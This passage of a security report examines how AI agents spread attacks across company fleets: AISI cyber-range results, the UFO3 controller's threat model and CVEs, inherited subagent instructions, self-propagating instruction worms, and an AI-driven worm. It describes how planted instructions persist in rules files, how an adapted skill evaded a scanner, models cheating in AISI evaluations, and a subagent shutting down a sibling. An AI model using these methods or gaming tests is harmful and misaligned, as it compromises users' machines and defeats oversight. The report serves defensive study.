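With the expert's plan, the three successful models completed the simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes. In the other runs, the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of success, partly because the agents wrote their own task lists. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but did not get into the target. Opus 4.5 failed only one of its 20 tasks, obtaining the administrator's credentials, and reached the protected file another way.

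These results are also the best of several runs, so an average attempt would have done worse. The judge was a copy of the model under test, although Mamun and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand in the runs with an expert's plan. Many failures came from badly formed commands, unstable connections and mishandled credentials. One agent used about 260,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, trying and failing to get a single set of credentials. A desktop-control agent with a remote session already open on its screen would avoid most of those commands, but it could fail in other ways, such as clicking in the wrong window.

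Agents from the same period did much worse when they had to start outside the network. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a specialised attack agent and a general-purpose coding agent, both existing tools running Sonnet 4.5, on a 46-host network from a cyber defence exercise. Both found machines and possible weaknesses, and one broke into a first machine in all three of its runs. Neither reached lateral movement before infrastructure faults ended the runs after two to five and a half hours. The same model had completed every task in the simpler Windows scenario, where it started inside the network with an expert's plan. The networks were too different for a strict comparison, but the better starting position probably explains much of the gap.

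### The UK's simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs similar tests on newer models. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

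According to AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In tests AISI published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In both rounds of tests, the intruder started inside a small, undefended network.

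Attackers can also use models that no developer supervises. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. Safeguards on the leading commercial models may therefore delay this kind of misuse by only months, if the gap stays about the same.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a much harder network, whose designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows directories, for the corporate, management and research parts of a fictional company. The network also had endpoint protection, software that looks for attacks on each machine, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Keeping administrator logins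 on one machine removes many of the edges that Dunagan and colleagues worried about.

The models started on a Linux machine with network access but no credentials for the company's directories, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

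Zero Energy was easier in some respects than AISI had intended. A fault in the router's settings let the models connect from their starting machine to protected internal services on the most valuable servers without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets from the rest of the system, because it did not work well in the simulation. Without it, an attacker who controls a machine can more easily take over the accounts signed in on it. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test starting points outside and inside the network.

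AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

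AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason for caution. A model might reach the goal by a route the test's designers did not intend. Real attackers can use any route, so such a result still counts if companies have similar faults, but not if the fault exists only in the test software. Even so, the change since The Last Ones is striking, because the Astra models found their own way through a network with much stronger controls.

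### Capability under instruction and risk in ordinary use

All these tests measure what an agent can do when somebody tells it to attack, and none began with an office task and an instruction hidden in an invoice. AISI's results also apply to companies that don't use agents, because the attacker in those simulations supplies the AI. AdvCUA is closer to the clerk's company because its attacker is an employee who misuses an agent already installed on a workstation.

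An ordinary agent compromises the fleet in that way only if the planted instruction changes what it does, a path to the other machines exists, the agent follows that path successfully, and nobody can stop it in time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the instruction works once in 200 times, 10% of desktops have a path, the agent succeeds on a third of those paths, and nobody is watching. The chance that one such invoice compromises the fleet is then 1/200 × 1/10 × 1/3, or 1 in 6,000. If the agent never failed on a path, the chance would be 1 in 2,000. If it still succeeded on only a third of paths, but every desktop had one because the administrator account was left signed in on all 50, the chance would be 1 in 600.

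With these invented figures, the company's own account settings matter more than the agent's skill. The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't. Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models may resist planted instructions better, which would lower the first factor. But a more capable attacker can find edges the company did not know about, as both Astra models did in Zero Energy. In that case, the 10% taken from login records is too low, and a desktop with an apparent reach of 1 may have a larger one.

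## The controller that gives work to many machines

An attacker who takes over the controller can reach other desktops in fewer steps than with stolen passwords, because every device agent in the fleet already accepts tasks from the controller. If the controller manages 50 desktops, the attacker can reach all 50.

UFO³, which Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, is convenient for studying this risk because its code is open. *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes the system's design in enough detail to follow a request from the user to the machines and back.

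### One request through UFO3

In one example from the UFO3 paper, a user asks the system to collect the warnings and errors from the logs of several Linux servers, enter them in an Excel sheet on a Windows desktop and email the report to the operations engineer.

Before any request arrives, the controller needs a register of devices. An administrator lists each device in a configuration file, the device agent adds a list of its tools, and the machine reports its operating system, hardware and current load. The controller merges this into one profile per device. According to Microsoft's *Agent Registration & Profiling*, any service that implements UFO's protocol for receiving tasks and returning results can join the register.

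A language model in the controller then reads the request and the profiles and writes a plan. The plan is a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Zhang and colleagues write it as C = (T, E), where T is the tasks and E is the arrows. Each task has a name, a plain-language description, tips for the device agent, an assigned device, a status and the tasks it depends on. The log request becomes five tasks. Three read the logs on three servers at the same time, one enters the results in Excel, and the last sends the email.

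An ordinary program, not a model, decides when to send each task. If s(t) is the status of task t, the rule is:

ready(t) ⇔ s(t) = pending, and s(u) = completed for every arrow (u, t) in E

The three log tasks don't depend on other tasks, so they start at once. The controller sends them over connections that stay open, which lets either side send a message at any time.

On Linux, the device agent types terminal commands. On Windows, it takes screenshots, clicks and types, and can also use the internal APIs of some programs. Every device agent has one part that uses the model to choose commands and another that runs on the machine and carries them out without evaluating them. A single copy of the first part can direct several machines.

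When a device agent returns its result, the controller stops sending new tasks while its model reads the result and proposes changes to the plan. A program checks the changed plan, and the controller then resumes sending tasks. The model can add tasks and can remove or rewrite any that have not started. In the log request, this is how text from the Linux servers gets into the instructions for the Windows desktop.

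### How well it worked

Five volunteers suggested 55 tasks of the kind they would give a digital assistant. The test fleet had one Windows desktop, three Linux workstations and a Linux machine with graphics processors, and all the agents used the same GPT-5 model. UFO3 completed 70.9% of the tasks (39 of 55) and 83.3% of the subtasks. The volunteers judged the tasks and a language model judged the subtasks. The task completion rate is lower because one failed subtask can make a whole task fail.

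The average request took 243.7 seconds, 31% less than the 352.5 seconds that planning and all the subtasks would have taken one after another. Zhang and colleagues calculated the longer time by adding the durations of the parts, without running the tasks in sequence. They did not compare UFO3 with another system because they knew of none that could do the same work across Windows and Linux.

Only one of the five machines was under screen control, and tasks on it succeeded less often, partly because screen layouts vary. The figures therefore come from a fleet of mostly terminal agents. The design can also be used for other fleets, and Microsoft's *UFO² as UFO³ Galaxy Device* describes managing several Windows desktops from one control plane. A 70.9% success rate is disappointing for a user but probably good enough for an attacker, who can resend failed tasks.

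### The same path as a threat model

An attacker might plant text where a device agent will read it, or might control a machine in the fleet or the controller. The table lists the steps of a request in order, with the check that would limit the damage at each step.

| Step | What an attacker could forge or poison | What could follow on other machines | Check that belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
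| Registration | A false device, or a false profile of a real one | The controller sends the device tasks and data meant for another machine | A separate key for each machine, and a role that an administrator approves and the server enforces |
| Planning | The user's request, or a profile the model reads | Harmful tasks go out to several machines in an ordinary-looking plan | Confirm who sent the request, and compare each task with what that user may do on that machine |
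| Dispatch | A task message that seems to come from the controller | Another device agent carries out the attacker's task | The device agent verifies the sender and that the task belongs to an approved plan |
| Execution | Text on the screen or in a file | The agent misuses the logins and network connections of its machine | An account with few permissions, and a local list of allowed actions |
| Returned result | A false report of success, or text containing instructions | Later tasks start too early or use false data | Record which machine the result came from, restrict its format, and verify important claims independently |
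| Rewritten plan | The changes the model makes after reading a poisoned result | Tasks on more trusted machines change | Repeat the planning check, and ask a person before a result adds a machine, recipient or permission |

A false profile can do harm without containing any instructions. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the controller queries four machines about their hardware and workload and uses the answers to assign heavy computing tasks. An attacker who controls one of the machines could make it report an idle processor so that the controller sends it tasks, then read any data that comes with them.

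### Authentication and permissions

Zhang and colleagues call the communication protocol secure but say little about how it checks identities. They list authentication, along with logging and metrics, among the "hooks" in the message-handling layer, as does Microsoft's *Agent Interaction Protocol (AIP)*. A hook is a place where developers can add their own code, so the protection depends on what developers add.

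The device agents also need considerable permissions. One benchmark task requires adding a user to the group with administrator rights, and others require stopping services on every Linux machine. Zhang and colleagues say that the hard tasks involve high privilege levels.

The UFO3 paper acknowledges that one agent's wrong result can make a whole request fail, and it proposes better self-checking and task isolation as future work. Its fault tests cover only lost connections, not a machine that stays connected and returns false results. When one machine disconnected and came back, UFO3 repeated that machine's task. When the machine stayed disconnected, UFO3 finished the other tasks and noted the failure. When all the Linux machines were unavailable, it reported that the request had failed.

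CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, listed a vulnerability in this part of UFO in May 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46414* (2026) explains that the server accepted whatever role a client claimed in a task message. A machine registered as an ordinary device could claim to be the controller and give tasks to another device. It needed only the server's access token, which all clients shared. A client could also register under the name of a connected machine and replace it in the register. The record rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

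In the example of 50 desktops with different passwords and no shared account, each desktop had a reach of 1. If the company ran the affected version of UFO on them, an attacker who controlled one desktop and found the shared token there could send tasks to the other 49. The reach would then be 50, though the attacker could use the other 49 only for what their device agents are allowed to do. Like a saved remote-desktop connection, this path would not appear in a graph built from login records.

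Other records describe related flaws:

- *CVE-2026-46416* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, explains that the server could send one client's responses to whichever client had connected most recently. Version 3.0.4 fixed this.
- According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-46544* (2026), a client could receive the stored result of somebody else's finished task.
- Rapid7's *CVE-2026-54568* reports that, until version 3.0.6, a device could read another device's system information.
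- Until version 3.0.7, a client could block another client's session by claiming its identifier first, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55440* (2026) describes.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73296* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes services for controlling Android phones that required no authentication at all. A remote attacker could view a connected phone's screen, tap and type. Version 3.0.8 fixed this in August.

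Only a client that had already logged in to the server could exploit these flaws, except for those in the phone services. The server checked that the client belonged to the fleet but did not properly check what it was allowed to do. UFO is research software, and the records describe flaws in its code, not attacks on companies. A commercial controller may have better code, but it has to make the same checks. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, also has a single control plane, and its *Gateway protocol* requires every client to declare a role and scope when it connects. This declaration limits a client only if the server enforces it on every later message.

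### When one machine's result becomes another's instructions

Strict authentication would not stop a poisoned result, because the result can come from a genuine device whose agent is working as intended. In the log request, one of the Linux servers might run a public website and log the text that strangers type into its forms, which could include an instruction. The Linux agent copies the log entry into its result, and the controller's model reads it before writing the next task for the Windows desktop, where the company's mail is open. Neither the stranger nor the Linux server needs access to that desktop.

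The result a machine returns is a weak point because it goes back to the controller, which has authority over the other machines. A company may block its public server from connecting to its office desktops, yet the server's output still reaches them through the controller. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions. Microsoft warns of this problem with the Model Context Protocol, the tool interface that UFO3's device agents use. It notes that an injection that would only leak data from a simple chat program could, with this interface, let an attacker run code remotely.

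UFO3 routinely passes text between machines this way. It made an average of 5.91 changes to the plan per request, of which 5.20 (about 88%) modified existing tasks and 0.41 added new ones. Zhang and colleagues say the modifications mostly added the results of earlier tasks to later ones. A security team can't treat such a change as suspicious in itself, because most requests involve several.

None of the five questions in the evaluation concerned planted instructions, so the results do not show how often one would succeed. A planted instruction would fail if the device agent left it out of the result or the controller's model ignored it. But both used the same GPT-5 model in the tests, and text that misleads one copy of a model may well mislead another. The instruction would reach several machines at once if the controller included it in several tasks, and it could spread further if it contained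 a command for each agent to repeat it.

One remedy is to give each source a trust level and give each task the lowest level among its inputs. If L(q) is the level of the user's request and L(r₁) to L(rₖ) are the levels of the results the task uses, the task's level is:

L(t) = min(L(q), L(r₁), …, L(rₖ))

Suppose the user's request has level 3, two internal servers have level 2, and the public web server has level 1. A task that uses all three logs has level 1. An ordinary program outside the model could let a level 1 task fill cells in the report but not choose who receives it. The operations engineer's address would come from the company directory before the model read any log. A planted instruction might still put nonsense in the report, but it could not send the report to a stranger.

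This approach has a drawback, because results often should influence the plan. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the user tells UFO3 to carry out all the tasks in a spreadsheet on the Linux servers and write a summary of each result beside it. The user wants the controller to treat the rows as instructions, so strictly separating data from instructions would prevent the work. But anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can in effect give orders to the servers. The company would have to restrict who can edit it, or show the user the finished plan before the controller sends anything.

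False reports of success need a different check. UFO3 lets a task begin once the tasks before it have the status "completed", and that status depends on what the device agents report. In one benchmark task, the controller looks up known flaws in a Linux program and has each machine install an update if necessary. A compromised server could report an update it never installed, and the user would receive false reassurance. A separate scan of the server's software could detect this if it did not rely on the same device agent.

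### What the formal verification covers

Zhang and colleagues give a proof sketch for three rules about the plan: each task has at most one assigned device at a time, the plan never contains a cycle, and the model can change only tasks that have not started. They also used a program to check every reachable state of a small formal model of the system. With three tasks and three devices, it found 7,168 distinct states, with no broken rule and no deadlock.

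The model was much simpler than UFO3. The researchers replaced the test for cycles with the constant "true" and the plan edits with steps that changed nothing, and the three tasks had no dependencies. The computer check therefore supports the device assignment rule in a small case, but provides very little evidence about plan rewriting, which is supported instead by the proof sketch.

Even a complete proof would not cover most of the threat model. A plan to copy the customer list from one desktop and use another to email it to a stranger can satisfy all three rules, because none of them concerns who gave the order, whether the tasks match the user's request, or whether a result is true.

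Still, two parts of this design are useful for security. A poisoned result cannot alter a task that is already running, and every change must pass a program's check before the controller sends further tasks. A developer could add rules about permissions and trust levels to that check, which would then block any proposal from the model that broke them before it reached a machine.

### What subagents inherit

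UFO3's device agents receive a task description and some tips, not everything the controller has read. Some other systems pass on much more. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines three frameworks in which an agent can start subagents, which each do part of a job. It assumes that an attacker has already planted an instruction in one agent and studies what happens to the others.

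OpenClaw can give a subagent a full copy of the memory of its parent, the agent that started it. The copy includes any instruction already planted in the parent's memory. If every agent copies its memory in this way, an instruction planted in the main agent reaches all its descendants. A subagent can also fall back on its parent's stored logins.

In one test, the researchers told the main agent to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had the main agent start a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the subagent a message containing "popcorn", the subagent read out the file, although nobody had given it that rule directly.

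OpenClaw also gave subagents nearly all the available tools, whatever their job. In a second test, a subagent ran a disguised program and set it to restart at every login. Another subagent shut down a sibling that was tracking the price of Bitcoin, although it had not started that sibling and had no authority over it. If the sibling had been monitoring the others for signs of attack, that monitoring would have stopped. Removing a planted instruction from the parent doesn't remove it from subagents that are already running, because they keep their own copies.

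The attacks also worked with models from five other vendors, which supports Cai and colleagues' view that the fault lies in the framework. But the researchers demonstrated the attacks in a single container, switched on terminal access themselves, and gave no success rates. The demonstrations show that instructions and permissions can pass between agents, but not how often this would happen across a real fleet. If the subagents ran on different desktops, copying the parent's stored logins would also put them on every desktop, where an attacker could look for them.

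The other two frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, give a subagent only the instructions that its parent selects. UFO3 works similarly, so a planted instruction reaches another machine only if the controller's model copies it into a task or acts on it. This gives limited protection, because the model routinely copies results into later tasks.

### Central management tools without AI

Criminals have already attacked the central tools that companies use to manage large numbers of computers. On 2 July 2021, attackers using the REvil ransomware exploited flaws in Kaseya VSA, a program that IT service companies use to manage their customers' machines. They used the VSA servers to send the ransomware, disguised as a routine update, to those machines. Kaseya estimated that the attack affected fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 businesses that those customers served. The Swedish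 supermarket chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because its tills no longer worked.

The businesses' computers were set up to accept software from the VSA server, so the attackers did not have to break into each business separately. A machine running a UFO3 device agent is in much the same position, because it carries out the tasks the controller sends.

An agent controller could be even more useful to an attacker in one way, because the attacker could describe a goal in ordinary language and leave each device agent to work out the steps, even in programs that work only through the screen. Ransomware, by contrast, has to suit the machines it runs on. But the model may refuse a malicious task or fail at it, as UFO3 failed at 29% of its ordinary tasks. Researchers have also shown that an intruder can use a desktop agent as remote-control software, so an attacker may want control of the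 agents even without a plan for the whole fleet.

### One place for policy and logs

A controller also helps defenders. If 50 employees each install their own agent, the company has 50 sets of permissions and 50 logs, some of which nobody will read. With a controller, the company can set the rules once and see which tasks went to which machines. UFO3 records each agent's actions and stated reasoning, along with the plan before and after each change. If the Windows desktop sent a suspicious email, an investigator could use these records to find the log entry where the task was changed.

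Microsoft is building similar controls into its commercial products. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) argues that the operating system should provide containment, identity and manageability for agents. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes marking the processes an agent starts, so that they can be traced to it in logs, and filtering its access to files and networks. The agent still runs in the user's session, so it keeps the user's ambient authority except where a filter removes it. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reports that security teams can search the logs of Agent 365, Microsoft's management service for agents, for risky configurations. The service also shows administrators which agents employees are running locally and lets them restrict unapproved ones. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products and don't include any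 measure of how many attacks the controls would stop.

Cai and colleagues also propose a central component, a registry that fixes each subagent's permissions when it starts and checks every later action against them. A parent agent cannot grant a permission it does not have, and no prompt can add permissions later. They reason that this would have blocked the disguised program and the unauthorised shutdown. The registry would not stop a subagent from misusing a tool that its job requires, such as a mail program.

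Central control helps most against ordinary mistakes and attackers who control only one device. A program on the controller, separate from the planning model, can reject a task even if the model has been fooled. But an attacker who takes over the controller may be able to switch off its checks, change its rules and delete its logs. The company should therefore keep a copy of the logs on a server that the controller cannot alter.

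Each device agent also needs its own limits, such as a ban on changing suppliers' bank details, which it applies whatever the controller sends. An attacker who took over the controller could then enter false invoices but could not redirect payments through that agent. Letting the controller update these limits on all 50 desktops would save maintenance work, but it would also let the attacker change them.

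## Instructions and malware that spread between agents' machines

An attack can also spread across a fleet that has no controller. A worm copies itself from one machine to the next, and each new copy looks for further machines. An instruction worm is text that an agent reads, stores and passes on to other agents, which then do the same, so it can only infect machines with agents on them. An AI-driven computer worm is malware that brings its own language model and uses it to work out how to break into each machine it finds. It can infect any machine with a weakness it can exploit.

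### How an instruction passes from agent to agent

Suppose a clerk's agent reads a supplier's report that contains a planted instruction. The instruction spreads only if the agent does three things. First, the agent must follow the instruction, which is ordinary prompt injection. Second, it must save the instruction, perhaps reworded, somewhere it will read again, such as its memory or a task list. Third, when the clerk later asks for a handover note, the agent must copy the instruction into the note, where a colleague's agent will read it.

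The cycle breaks if any step fails. An agent can't carry the instruction into next week's handover note if it keeps nothing between tasks, and it can't pass the instruction on if it can't write anything other agents read.

Matsuoka describes an early demonstration called Morris II, in which researchers built email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant infected another assistant. Those assistants only handled email, but the agents in later experiments could also edit files and run programs.

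### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026; not the group that built UFO3) tested the full cycle on OpenClaw, whose agents can run terminal commands, control a browser and exchange messages in chat apps. At the start of each session, OpenClaw loads several text files into the model, including one with the agent's operating rules. The agent can edit that file, so an instruction saved there is loaded in every later session with the same authority as the owner's rules.

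The attacker in these tests could post in a chat channel that the agents read, control a web page and publish a skill (an installable package of instructions and code), but had no access to anyone's computer. The researchers paired each of these three routes with each of three harmful actions: collecting information about the machine, wasting its computing power, and fetching further instructions from the web. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials in total. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instruction, carried out the harmful action after a restart and passed the instruction on during a routine exchange.

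| Route | Success across all models | Lowest and highest model | Average length of chain, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 37% and 73% | 4.1 agents |
| Skill | 82% | 53% and 91% | 4.8 agents |
| Direct message | 55% | 31% and 96% | 3.0 agents |

The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. In a separate persistence test, the instruction was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 trials.

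A web page or skill delivers the same text every time, but each agent rewrote direct messages before passing them on, so chains that relied on these messages were shorter. An order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer, which the next agent was less likely to follow.

Some features of the tests made the attack easier. An infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade each target, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. The repeated attempts raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% on the first attempt to 78%. The researchers also installed the malicious skills in advance, so the 82% probably doesn't account for how hard it is to get a victim to install one. All the agents ran on one physical computer and communicated through a simulated chat channel. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for the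 agent's attention and people may notice a strange request.

Hermes Agent has the same weakness as OpenClaw. It scans new skills for dangerous code and blocked the original attack every time, but the scanner missed an adapted version, which succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. With the same model, the skill route succeeded 91% of the time on OpenClaw.

### Safeguards that stop the damage but not the spread

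The AgentWorm paper also tested safeguards on four of the models. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. Even the most specific written warning in the agents' own files, which told them never to change their configuration at an outsider's request, only reduced the rate to 37%. The warning and the planted instruction were in the same file, and models often followed the instruction because it was more concrete.

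Restricting terminal commands stopped all the harmful actions, but agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, because they could edit files and send messages without the terminal. A company that monitors only for suspicious commands might see none on its 50 desktops even though all 50 agents carry the instruction. The next agent to receive it might have a terminal and be able to carry out the harmful action.

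Running the agent's tools in a disposable container reduced every stage to zero. The agent could still change its rules file, but only inside the container, and the change disappeared when the session ended. The small number of trials matters little because this result follows from the design. However, useful changes also disappear unless somebody saves them separately.

The researchers found no use of this container setting in 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. Many were templates or backups, and only 14 of the files they had collected came from active deployments. The sample is a weak guide to OpenClaw's roughly 40,000 active installations, but the setting is probably not common.

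### Spreading between different agent platforms

In May 2026, Zha and Wang reported similar attacks on three open-source platforms in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*. They did not name the platforms because the developers were still fixing the flaws. They wrote a program that searches a platform's source code for stored files whose contents later reach the model, and it found 31. The model receives 26 of them as part of a user's request and the other five as background rules. Planted text worked better in the first group, probably because models treat a user's request as something to do now.

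The attack exploited a scheduled check, in which an agent wakes up at regular intervals and reads its task list. A single chat message led the first agent to add the planted instruction to its list. At the next check, it read the list and posted the instruction in a shared channel, where other agents found it. The instruction passed through a chain of three agents on each platform and also crossed between platforms. Nobody had to do anything after the first message, and how fast the instruction spread depended mainly on the time between checks.

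In one test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed an attacker's instructions to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried them out. Each agent that writes messages therefore has an edge in the access graph to every agent that reads them.

Zha and Wang show that these chains are possible, but they give little idea of how often the chains would succeed because they don't report the number of trials or the success rates by route. Their 100% compliance figure comes from two older, small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

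### Breaking the cycle by controlling what an agent rereads

Switching off permissions was a crude remedy. Removing the messaging permission stopped an agent from passing on the instruction but not from keeping it, and removing the file-writing permission did the reverse. Removing both stopped the worm but also prevented most of the agent's useful work.

Zha and Wang therefore propose a defence called RTW-A, which looks at the order of events. They write the dangerous sequence as:

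W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) means writing untrusted content to a file f, R(f) means later loading that file into the model, and A is a high-risk action, such as sending a message or changing a start-up file. The symbol ≺ means "comes before". Each event may be harmless by itself, so the defence tries to prevent the full sequence. A program outside the model enforces four rules:

- The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and main rules. An administrator updates them separately.
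- The agent may write to ordinary files, but the program will not load a file with untrusted content into the model while the agent can still take high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a holding area. The program moves them into trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format that leaves no room for commands.
- After the agent reads outside content, the program blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them, until a separate check clears the content or the agent starts afresh.

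On one of the three platforms, RTW-A blocked every attack chain that the researchers had demonstrated, while the agents continued to handle ordinary requests. The researchers have not published tests on the other two platforms, a count of blocked attacks or a measure of the delay. They acknowledge that agents can no longer keep free-form notes in trusted memory, and that the program may restrict harmless work because it treats everything an agent writes after reading untrusted content as untrusted.

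The fourth rule would probably slow office work the most, because many office tasks consist of reading something from outside and replying to it. The clerk's agent, for example, reads outside content whenever it opens an invoice, and would then need approval to email anyone about it.

Zha and Wang also prove that the dangerous sequence cannot occur under RTW-A, as long as the program detects every relevant read and every high-risk action. This condition is hard to meet on a desktop, where an agent could open a marked file in an ordinary text editor and read it from a screenshot. As with payments, the program would also have to work out which clicks are high-risk. Zha and Wang accept that agents with direct access to files would need enforcement by the operating system or a container.

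### When an instruction keeps spreading

Whether an instruction spreads or dies out depends on how many agents each infected agent infects in turn. Suppose that in each cycle, for instance a working day, k other agents read what an infected agent writes, and each adopts the instruction and passes it on with probability q. The average number of new infections per infected agent is then:

R = kq

If k is 20 and q is 1%, R is 0.2. The first infected agent leads to an average of 0.2 more, those lead to 0.04 more, and so on. When R is below 1, the average total, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), or 1.25 agents in this example.

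If 200 agents read each infected agent's output and each reader has a 1% chance of being infected, each infected agent infects two others on average (R = 2). The number of new infections then doubles on average each cycle until most agents are infected, though about one outbreak in five would die out early by chance. A company can therefore turn a harmless failure rate into an outbreak by letting more agents read each other's work, even if the model's resistance stays the same.

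Zhang and colleagues use the same formula for OpenClaw. They assume five contacts per cycle and get an R of 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least. They project that between 37% and 58% of agents would stay infected even if owners cleaned half the infected agents every cycle. These estimates depend on the assumed contact rate and on success rates from tests that allowed up to 24 turns of persuasion per target.

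The simple calculation assumes that an infected agent passes the instruction on for only one cycle. An agent that has saved the instruction can pass it on for much longer. If the same 20 agents read its output for six cycles, each has a 5.9% chance of adopting the instruction (1 − 0.99⁶), and R rises from 0.2 to about 1.17. With five cycles, R would be 0.98, so in this example clearing the agents' memories at least every five cycles would be enough to make the instruction die out.

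It also assumes that agents succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they all run the same model. A q of 1% could mean that each agent has a 1% chance of following any planted text, or that one wording in 100 works on every agent and the rest work on none. With 20 readers, both cases average 0.2 new infections, but in the second a successful wording infects all 20. An attacker with access to the same model could test wordings privately and send only one that works.

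Finally, the formula assumes that agents are well mixed, so that any agent is equally likely to read any other's output. Real companies are divided into teams, and agents in a small team may keep sending the instruction to colleagues who already have it, which slows the spread. A folder shared by the whole company speeds it up, because a single document can reach every agent that reads the folder. If all the agents load the same memory, one bad entry can reach the entire fleet without any agent passing it on.

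Spread between groups can also matter more than spread within them. Suppose each infected agent infects an average of 0.5 others in its own department and 0.6 in another. The instruction would die out in either department alone, but across both, R is 1.1, so it can keep spreading. In a less symmetrical example from Matsuoka, the combined R is 1.092, and isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381. The inputs are invented, but the examples show why a company can't test each department separately and conclude that the whole fleet is safe.

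### Spread through ordinary files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) studies personal assistants that have private memories, cannot contact each other, and act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit something. In simulated offices and households, 3 to 12 people exchanged reports, code and other files, one of which contained an instruction planted by the researchers.

In larger simulations, the instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than those in the cross-platform tests, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. Even in the busiest of the standard simulations, assistants received an average of only 4.6 files from others. With so few exchanges, R can exceed 1 only if more than about 22% (1/4.6) of them pass on the infection, so widespread infection suggests a high q.

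In the main version of the attack, infected assistants sent each new document to a web service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the instruction. Without the service, the assistants had to reproduce the instruction themselves, and it degraded at each hand-off. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would therefore stop the stronger version. The researchers tuned the wording separately for each model, but they tested it on files and goals they had not used for tuning.

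The clerk's company therefore cannot separate its agents just by giving each one a private memory, because ordinary handover notes can connect agents whose machines have no network route to each other.

### Malware that plans its own way in

Earlier computer worms carried a fixed set of attack methods. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a known flaw in Windows, so patching that flaw protected a machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experimental worm that chooses a method for each machine.

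Each copy of the worm looks for other machines, breaks into one through a weakness it finds, obtains administrator rights and starts a new copy there. A language model proposes each step and revises the plan when something fails. The researchers used a freely available model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor. Copies on machines without a suitable processor can send their prompts to infected machines that have one. An AI company cannot stop such a worm by closing an account, because the worm uses no commercial service.

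The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. On average, it found the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, gained elevated access to 23.1 and placed working copies on 20.4. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm gained elevated access to 70% of all 33 machines. The paper's headline figure, 73.8% of the network, is a percentage of only the machines whose weaknesses the worm had found.

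The network was deliberately vulnerable: every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had software to detect attacks, and each could connect to all the others. The 70% figure therefore gives almost no indication of how much of a real company's network would be compromised. The result does show that a small model can keep a worm spreading when there are enough weaknesses to find.

Individual attempts to gain elevated access succeeded 44% of the time. About two-thirds of the failures came from badly formed commands, and other copies of the worm could try again later. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³), although some machines were much harder than others. The copies also immediately shared every password they found, which makes the worm considerably more dangerous to companies that reuse administrator passwords.

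Patching remains useful but has to be faster. On three machines, the researchers planted flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm gained administrator rights in 41 of 67 attempts.

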